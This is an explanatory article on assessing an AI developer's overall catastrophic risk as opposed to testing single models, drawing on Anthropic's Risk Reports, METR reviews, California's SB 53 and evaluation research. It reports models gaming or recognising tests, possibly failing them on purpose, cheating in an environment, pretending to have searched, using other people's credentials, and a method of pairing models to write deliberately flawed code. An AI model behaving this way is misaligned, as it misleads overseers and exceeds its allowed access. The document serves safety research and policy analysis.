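# Assessing an AI developer's overall catastrophic risk, as distinct from testing its models one by one

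## What is the difference between testing a model and assessing a developer?

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, governments and outside researchers worry that these models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or working against the people who are supposed to control them. Since 2023, most of the effort to measure that danger has gone into testing models one at a time. A company trains a model, checks what it can do, adds protections if the results are worrying, and releases it. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, each published a broader assessment that covered a company rather than a single model.

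Testing a model and assessing its developer use much of the same evidence, but they can lead to different conclusions because the developer's overall risk depends on more than the model's abilities.

### Testing a model

A capability test is a structured test of whether one model can do a particular thing. MirrorCode, a joint project of METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, is a harmless example. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original's source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. This result doesn't show how many customers have asked for a copied program, or whether any of them meant to pirate one.

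Tests for dangerous abilities work on the same principle. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common methods. A developer can compare a new model with one it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, it is probably no more dangerous. Testers can also look for a bottleneck. If experts believe that novices fail at biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, testers can check whether the model can get a novice through laboratory procedures. More ambitiously, testers can simulate much of an attack by having novices attempt a mock version of the main steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference in success rates shows how much the model helps. Trials with human subjects take far longer than automated question sets, but they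 give better evidence about what would happen outside the test.

How a developer responds to test results depends on its safety framework, a published policy that names the dangers it tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer says it must have stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model in use, such as filtering its answers, monitoring users or protecting the model from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December of that year. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological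 or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had two levels. It would not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, and it required safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level even during development.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one but Anthropic had already put the stricter safeguards in place. The developer then reports the test results and safeguards in a system card, a document it publishes with the new model.

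The Frontier Model Forum's account of capability testing does not cover how to tell whether safeguards work, how to tell whether a model is aligned (roughly, whether it acts on the aims its developer intended), or how to monitor for harm after release. Some frameworks do require a further assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, but that assessment still concerns a single model before release.

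### Assessing a developer

Testing a company's newest model is a reasonable first step in estimating how likely the company's work is to lead to a catastrophe. An assessor also needs to know which other models the company still runs, including old and unreleased ones, and how well its safeguards work against real, persistent users, which may differ from how they performed in a trial. Protections can also vary between users of the same model. Anthropic, for example, exempts some vetted users from the filters that block dangerous chemistry and biology.

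Much of a model's use is out of public sight. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, often begins before anyone outside can try it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of the company's activities as a whole, says that Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. The company used the model for research, training other models, security and work on the safeguards themselves, in some settings without a human operator. A check made just before public release comes after some of this use has begun.

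### Hazard, exposure and risk

Hazard, exposure and risk are different things, though discussions of AI safety often confuse them. Hazard is what a model could do. Exposure is who can use the model, how often and for what. Risk is how likely harm is and how large it would be, and it depends on both hazard and exposure.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) already drew much of this distinction. It treated deployment as greatly increasing a model's exposure to the outside world, and therefore the possible risk. It also divided the hazard into what a model is capable of and what it has a propensity to do. For example, a model able to sabotage its developer's code poses a different danger if it might do so unprompted than if a criminal has to direct it.

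Closed and open models are probably the clearest example of equal hazard and unequal risk. When a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, it controls all access and can add filters, monitoring and bans. When it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train the refusals out of it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, says this retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that a search of the model-sharing site Hugging Face turns up some 15,000 models with their refusals removed. He expects that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack, if one comes, will involve either an open model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This is a forecast, but the reasoning behind it seems sound, since two models could get the same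 score on every biology test and still pose quite different risks to the public.

The same holds when no human intends harm. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean an AI model tampering with the organisation that uses it in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and it describes two contrasting cases. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything the models did. If models instead routinely ran significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do, Anthropic would consider it highly plausible, though the odds would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. A capability test covers only part of the difference between these cases. The rest depends on how the company organises its work, which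 managers can change at any time without training a new model.

The table sets out what each exercise covers.

| | Hazard | Exposure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Yes, for one ability of one model | No | No, though a simulated attack gives some measure of how much the model would help |
| System card | Yes, for the new model | In part: intended uses, restrictions and safeguards at release | In part: a judgement about the new model |
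| Developer-wide assessment | Yes, across the developer's models | Yes: outside users, internal use and safeguards in operation | Yes: a judgement for each route to catastrophe and for the whole |

A document can still cover a subject within its scope badly, and exposure seems to be the weak spot. Anthropic admits in its report that it knows less about how others use Claude Opus 4.6 than about how its own staff do, though it expects substantial use by governments and technology companies, including rival AI developers. The documents also overlap. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's Risk Reports share much of their content with system cards. The main differences are that a Risk Report covers the company's models and actions as of a set date and appears every three to six months instead of with each release.

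### What counts as a catastrophe

Whether a risk is high or low also depends on the outcome in question, and companies and legislators use the same words for different outcomes.

Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer generally to the most severe harms that advanced AI might do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no figure for deaths or damage. It also says that it is not adopting any statute's definition and that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

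California's legislators chose numbers. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, places duties on the developers of the largest models, and its definition of catastrophic risk has several conditions. As the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, sets them out, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

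- the killing or serious injuring of over 50 people, or
- property losses or damage worth over $1 billion.

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things. It may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may have acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may have evaded the control of its developer or user.

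Legislators also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They excluded information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model. So a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot would have given it too.

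The figure of 50 is a drafting choice that changed between versions of the bill. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and the Assembly's analysis from the month of enactment gives the final number. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors used this type of threshold in their study of AI-enabled terrorism because laws on advanced AI already use it. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a far higher threshold for "extreme" risk: tens of thousands of lives lost, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order.

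The plain and statutory meanings differ in more than scale. If an unsupervised AI agent shut down a payment network and caused $2 billion in losses, that could well be a catastrophe under SB 53, but probably not in Anthropic's usage, since the world's financial system would recover. One of the main routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers is AI speeding up research so much that, over several years, one country or company gains overwhelming power. This might never involve a single incident of the sort that SB 53's definition requires. A statement that a developer's catastrophic risk is "very low" therefore needs to come with a definition, and two such statements from different documents may not be comparable.

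### How the subject changed, 2023 to 2026

When Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models, many efforts to regulate AI focused on where people would use a system, such as the "high-risk" applications in the European Union's draft AI Act. They objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do great harm even in a seemingly harmless setting, so someone had to examine the model itself. They did not think testing was enough. They wanted developers to keep reassessing models after release, and suggested that even internal use by programmers might need a check beforehand. They also set aside what they called structural risks, which depend heavily on wider social, political and economic forces, because tests of a model reveal less about them.

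Companies mostly took up the part about thresholds. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, under which the company would adopt stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies.

The thresholds proved hard to apply. In its post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that models would clearly approach a threshold while the company remained unsure whether they had passed it. Biology was the worst case. Models began passing most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that it was high. Longer laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but they gave ambiguous results and took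 so long that developers had released more powerful models by the time they finished. The company had similar trouble with its threshold for automating AI research. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February 2026 that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had passed this threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had begun to write reports on the risk of sabotage instead of relying only on a judgement about whether a model had passed the threshold.

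Assessing a developer's overall risk grew partly out of testing individual models. Anthropic regards its May 2025 report on safeguards as a forerunner of its Risk Reports, which it first published in February 2026. METR, an outside organization, also started with individual models. During 2025 it assessed the risk from models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), that work prompted it to extend risk assessment across the industry. For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. For the danger that models act on aims of their own, METR now considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessment of a single model at its public release.

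Anthropic had other motives for the change besides better measurement. It explains that its earlier policy committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The rewrite that introduced Risk Reports ended that commitment, and the policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. A company that replaces a fixed rule with its own overall judgement has to explain more of its decisions, and it can also more easily excuse bad ones. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the new reports for their transparency but noted that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequately replacing them.

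## Why do model tests not add up to the developer's total risk?

Adding up the results in a developer's system cards would give the wrong total risk, even if the developer ran every test carefully and reported it honestly. Tests can miss abilities, and models can often recognise when they are being tested. The developer's models also handle far more tasks than anyone can test, and people can use several models, or many copies of one, together.

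### Failing a test is weak evidence of inability

A model that completes a task in testing can do it, but one that fails might still succeed with different instructions, different tools or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore treat test results as a lower bound on a model's ability.

Their best example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Other researchers then ran the same model inside Project Naptime, a framework that gave it a better way of working. It exploited 71% of the flaws with a single attempt and all of them with several.

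Two system cards may both report that a model failed a test even though the models differ greatly in ability, and people outside the company can draw out the undetected ability after release by building better tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities depend on context, prompting and the other software a model connects to, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Because each test result is only a lower bound, a total built from these results is also only a lower bound.

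How much a hidden ability matters depends on the danger. For misuse, it matters only if some person can bring it out. If a model acts on its own aims, testers would have to find every ability the model could bring out by itself, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a model might also fail tests on purpose.

### Models can often recognise a test

Testers also want to know how a model behaves, but their results can mislead if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

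In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.2 full transcripts and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from OpenAI's conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. In 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how people were overseeing it, compared with 0.12% of samples from ordinary use.

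The problem seems to be growing. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes each generation of models gets better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

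There is some evidence that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

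According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied heeded warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

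Other work suggests that the effect of models recognizing tests may be smaller than it looks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) attributes much of open models' apparent skill at recognizing tests to the formatting of benchmarks. With formatting controlled, the best open model scored 0.622, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

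Anthropic tried to measure directly how evaluation awareness affects behaviour by suppressing the internal signals of it in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic took this as some sign that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in its tests. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

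Testers also can't detect test awareness just by counting how often a model mentions being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six open models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no verbal sign of awareness. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable.

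On the present evidence, a model's awareness that it is being tested can make it look either safer or less safe, by amounts that vary between models and tests. An assessor therefore can't correct for it just by assuming that every model is less safe than it looks. Running more tests of the same kind probably won't cancel the error, because the models will tend to pick up on the same cues.

### Rare failures at high volume

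Even perfectly realistic tests would cover only a few cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails dangerously once in every 10 million tasks and the developer runs 1,000 realistic tests before release. The chance that none of them produces a dangerous failure is 99.99%.

By the statistical "rule of three", if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. At higher rates, a run without failures is even less likely. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%, which is 30,000 times the true rate in the example.

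The developer then releases the model, and customers give it 50 million tasks a month. The developer should expect five dangerous failures every month, and the chance of a month without any is below 1%. The table shows that a clean test run is weak evidence about use on this scale.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a month at that rate, in 50 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
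| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1,500 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 150 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 5 |

Failures can also seem rarer to the team behind one model than they are across the company. Suppose five models with the same failure rate share the 50 million tasks equally. The company can expect five failures a month in total, but each model has only one expected failure and a 37% chance of none, so its team might well regard a failure as a freak event.

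The five failures may not lead to catastrophe, since safeguards could catch them or users could do nothing with the answers. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and attackers who search for a model's weak points will find failures much more often than the average customer does.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Nobody can run 30 million careful tests for every danger, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller sets of tests. A model that refuses a request once might still answer it one time in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that a query produces the harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability, instead of recording a yes or no for each query.

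They then rank the queries by probability. With 1,000 queries, they can see what probability the top 1% and the top 0.1% exceed. If the probability rises in a regular pattern between those two points, they can extrapolate to the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query in 100,000.

To find the pattern, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From this they can also estimate the chance of at least one harmful answer across all *n* queries, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

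They tried the method on Claude models of the time, using queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts for the single worst query were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, so they erred towards caution, whereas a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. Forecasts of the chance of any harmful answer, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

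This is good enough to tell a developer which dangers deserve more work, but it is a rough measure of risk. A 20-fold error would turn the five monthly failures in the example into 100, or into one every four months. The researchers never checked a forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and going from 1,000 tests to 50 million tasks requires almost five. They also assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the test, which would not hold against adaptive attackers.

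OpenAI has tried another approach to the same problem. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This setting is far harder to recognise as a test, and OpenAI can use the rate of bad replies as a forecast to check after release. Across three releases, forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, though the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates had changed.

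Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't solve the problem of rare catastrophes. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in every 10 million. The main forecasts also left out employees, ChatGPT's enterprise customers, Codex and the programming interface, so even a perfect ChatGPT forecast would cover only part of the company's risk. OpenAI simulated employees' use of Codex in a separate experiment.

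Newer methods make rare failures artificially common and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweighting the results to fit the real one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break one tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. For example, if a failure takes seven steps of increasing severity, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last, its probability is 1 in 10 million, but testers can study it one step at a time. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 queries, but they used artificially generated prompts and studied only answers that ran on too long or repeated themselves. They caution that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

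### Safe models that are unsafe together

Refusal training is meant for cases where someone asks a single model for something harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied what someone could do with two models. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied but couldn't carry them out well. The strong model did the difficult part of the task, which looked harmless by itself, and the weak model did the easy, harmful part.

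In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, models had to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, for 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The researchers also had each model do both parts of the split task by itself, to check whether splitting the task was enough, but this helped very little.

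Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached at most 4%. The exact rates don't mean much because the problems were synthetic and another AI model, rather than security experts, graded the code. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a jump as large as Llama 2 70B's.

All these models are now several generations old, but the experiment still matters because success generally rose as either model improved, so the researchers expected the problem to get worse. Casper found thousands of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed, so a weak partner is also easy to find. Testers have since paid more attention to harm that can't be seen in any single request. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic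 argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. Such tests could catch a user who spreads a harmful request over several messages to one model, but not a user who takes the harmful part to another company's model.

When the researchers combined Anthropic's models only with each other on the same coding problems, the success rate never passed 4%, because all of them refused the harmful part. Anthropic could therefore have tested every combination of its own models, found almost no successful attacks, and still have supplied the model that did the skilled part of an attack. A company that sells a strong closed model and gives away a weaker open one might supply the models for both parts. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt concluded that developers should keep testing a model for as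 long as it is in use, because any new model, from any company, creates new combinations.

### Many copies of one model

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but tests often examine only one. Copies can divide up a long job, check each other's work and share what they find. The measured gain is sometimes modest. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, with one agent alone and 86.57% with several together. A single agent already did well on that test, which left little room for improvement. The gain could be much larger on a job too big for one agent.

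There is less research on many copies of one model than on pairs of different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt raised the risk only as a possibility, suggesting that many copies could dominate a social media platform even if one would have little impact. The strongest evidence that the number of agents matters comes from an accident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

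Copies of a model also share its flaws, so copies with similar inputs could easily make the same mistake at the same moment, which two employees rarely do. In the invented example, the five failures a month therefore needn't arrive one at a time. If a change to a shared tool triggers the fault, 500 copies might fail on the same afternoon, followed by more than eight years with no failures. The average would be the same, but the harm might be far worse, because staff who can deal with five separate failures may not be able to deal with 500 at once. Repeated tests of one copy might estimate the average rate, but they wouldn't reveal this clustering.

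### What model tests can establish

Model tests are still useful. The best argument for them is that they can show a model lacks a dangerous ability, and heavy use won't give it that ability, even though it turns rare failures into regular ones. Suppose a certain kind of biological attack requires a skill that the attackers lack and that no model can provide. The developer's models won't supply that skill, however many customers the developer has or copies it runs.

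It is hard to know that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart think tests could in principle establish this for misuse, provided that testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Testers can use versions of the model without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. That is probably enough to outdo amateurs, but it may not be enough against a government's specialists, and the advantage largely disappears if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart don't believe that current tests meet this standard. A model that fails by a wide margin despite this help is still much more likely to lack the ability than one that nearly passes. That holds only if the testers used good tools, because GPT-4 Turbo also seemed to fail by a wide margin until someone built better ones.

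Developers also use the argument in a comparative form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model shows no new worrying traits and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work. The comparison puts an upper limit on the hazard from the new model, but it doesn't account for how much use the model will add or what people might do with the two models together.

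Tests can also be repeated, unlike real use, so a developer can give the same tasks to each generation of models and see whether an old problem has returned or a fix has worked. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI uses its fixed tests this way, alongside monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for failures. The agents have found serious failures, including models that, according to Infobae, used other people's credentials to finish a task. But this kind of search doesn't show how often a failure happens in practice, so it can't replace fixed tests or monitoring.

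Finally, a developer can use a test to stop a release before anyone gets hurt, whereas usage records only exist once people have used the model. This advantage is greatest for misuse by outsiders, who need access to the model to misuse it. It is smaller for misalignment, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal deployment.

The defence is therefore strongest for abilities that a developer's models clearly lack. There are fewer and fewer of these, as Anthropic found with biology and AI research. The defence fails once a model may have the ability, because the risk then also depends on exposure and safeguards.

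## How does a developer assess all its models and safeguards together?

When a developer can no longer show that its models lack a dangerous ability, it has to base its safety case on who uses them and what would prevent harm. Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026 are the fullest published attempts to do this. In each, the company lists a few possible catastrophes, describes what it knows about its models and safeguards, and rates the risk from everything it does in words such as "low" and "very low".

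### The rules

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic said when announcing the policy that each report must show how the models' abilities, the safeguards and the threat models fit together. A threat model describes how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, including the people and steps involved. The report covers all the company's models, including those only its staff can use.

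Anthropic published the second report on 14 August, just within the six-month limit. On the same schedule, a third should follow between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Outsiders were still reviewing the August report on 20 October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of one section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

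Anthropic also publishes updates on individual models between reports, because new models appear more often than reports do. In April 2026 it published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a large advance on Opus 4.6, and rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". It revised its approach to these updates in May. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report covers the period up to 15 July. It therefore leaves out Claude Opus 5, which came out between that date and the report's publication, so readers must rely on that model's system card until the next report.

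Anthropic can remove text from the public version for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, but says it will keep such cuts to a minimum. In February it removed one appendix. The policy requires outside review in certain circumstances, and the reviewers must see all or nearly all of the removed text. When version 3 came out, none of Anthropic's models met the conditions for required review. An amendment in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request a review and approve the reviewers.

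These rules bind Anthropic only loosely. It amended the policy four times between the two reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it whenever it likes. Readers can check whether a report appeared on time and covered what it should have, but they can't hold the company to a particular level of risk.

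### Two earlier reports on sabotage

Anthropic first assessed a narrower question: whether its deployed models might act by themselves in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, from October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put this risk at very low, but not fully negligible. They described the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its policy, and published the report with an internal review and one from METR. Anthropic (2025) showed both sets of reviewers the passages it had cut from the public version and asked them whether the cuts were appropriate.

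A second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed on 10 February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time required a detailed case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote the report anyway because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This promise was sensible because it made the report depend on whether a model was clearly better than its predecessor, which is much easier to judge than whether it can automate research.

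Both reports covered only sabotage. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, which covered sabotage and three other dangers.

### How Anthropic builds a Risk Report

The company begins by choosing its threat models. In February, Anthropic used the four categories in its policy:

- **Sabotage:** an AI model tampers with the organisation that uses it.
- **Automated research and development (R&D):** AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals, lets it do catastrophic harm itself.
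- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to obtain them.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** better-resourced groups use AI to create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

The main considerations in choosing which risks to include are how bad the outcome could be and how plausible it is at the level of ability that models may soon reach. Anthropic argues for including sabotage partly because of how much it could add to the overall risk. It concentrates on versions of sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from a hypothetical 2% to at least 3%. An increase that large puts sabotage close to the top of the list. Anthropic also gave the practical reason that work on sabotage would give it early experience of problems it expects to face with other dangers.

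The developer then picks the model that matters most for each threat. For sabotage, in February, Anthropic picked Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model and the one its staff used most. For known weapons, it examined both Opus 4.6, which had the stricter set of protections, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model with only the lighter set. Sonnet 4 knew noticeably less biology and chemistry, but a criminal might still have found it easier to misuse.

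By August, the misalignment section centred on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. thezvi's post on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so without a company-wide report, outsiders might have learned nothing about what may be Anthropic's most capable model.

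Anthropic then describes what the chosen models can do and which safeguards apply. In February, the safeguards for known weapons were extensive, including real-time filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, checks on users exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model. For new weapons, the listed safeguard was continued monitoring of the models' abilities, and for automated R&D it was the same monitoring plus checks for dangerous goals. Monitoring an ability doesn't make it less dangerous, so the favourable ratings for these two threats rested mostly on what Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do. That reassurance disappears as models improve.

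According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems. The company believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also built a test called CoBench from problems its staff had already solved. For each problem, a model has to find the root cause. thezvi reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, the scores understate how much of the staff's everyday work the models can do, and they probably exaggerate Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview.

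Anthropic rates each threat both for what the company adds to the risk from rivals and for what would happen if every developer behaved as it does. It then checks its remaining models. In February's sabotage section, it looked separately at a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and at Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5. Concentrating on a featured model saves a great deal of work if that model is the most dangerous. But assessing models one at a time can miss what people could do with two of them together.

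Anthropic doesn't add up the four ratings. In February and again in August, it concluded that the risk from each threat was low and that its work therefore passed a "societal cost-benefit test", given the good it believes it does as a leading AI company. thezvi remarks that the company can't be objective about this, and its conclusion depends on benefits that are even harder to measure than the risks.

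### The ratings

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated R&D | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low |

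Anthropic raised the misalignment rating after security incidents involving AI agents. It raised the rating for known weapons after discovering that its biology filters had been off for some contractors for eleven months, and now says the rating should have been "low" in February too.

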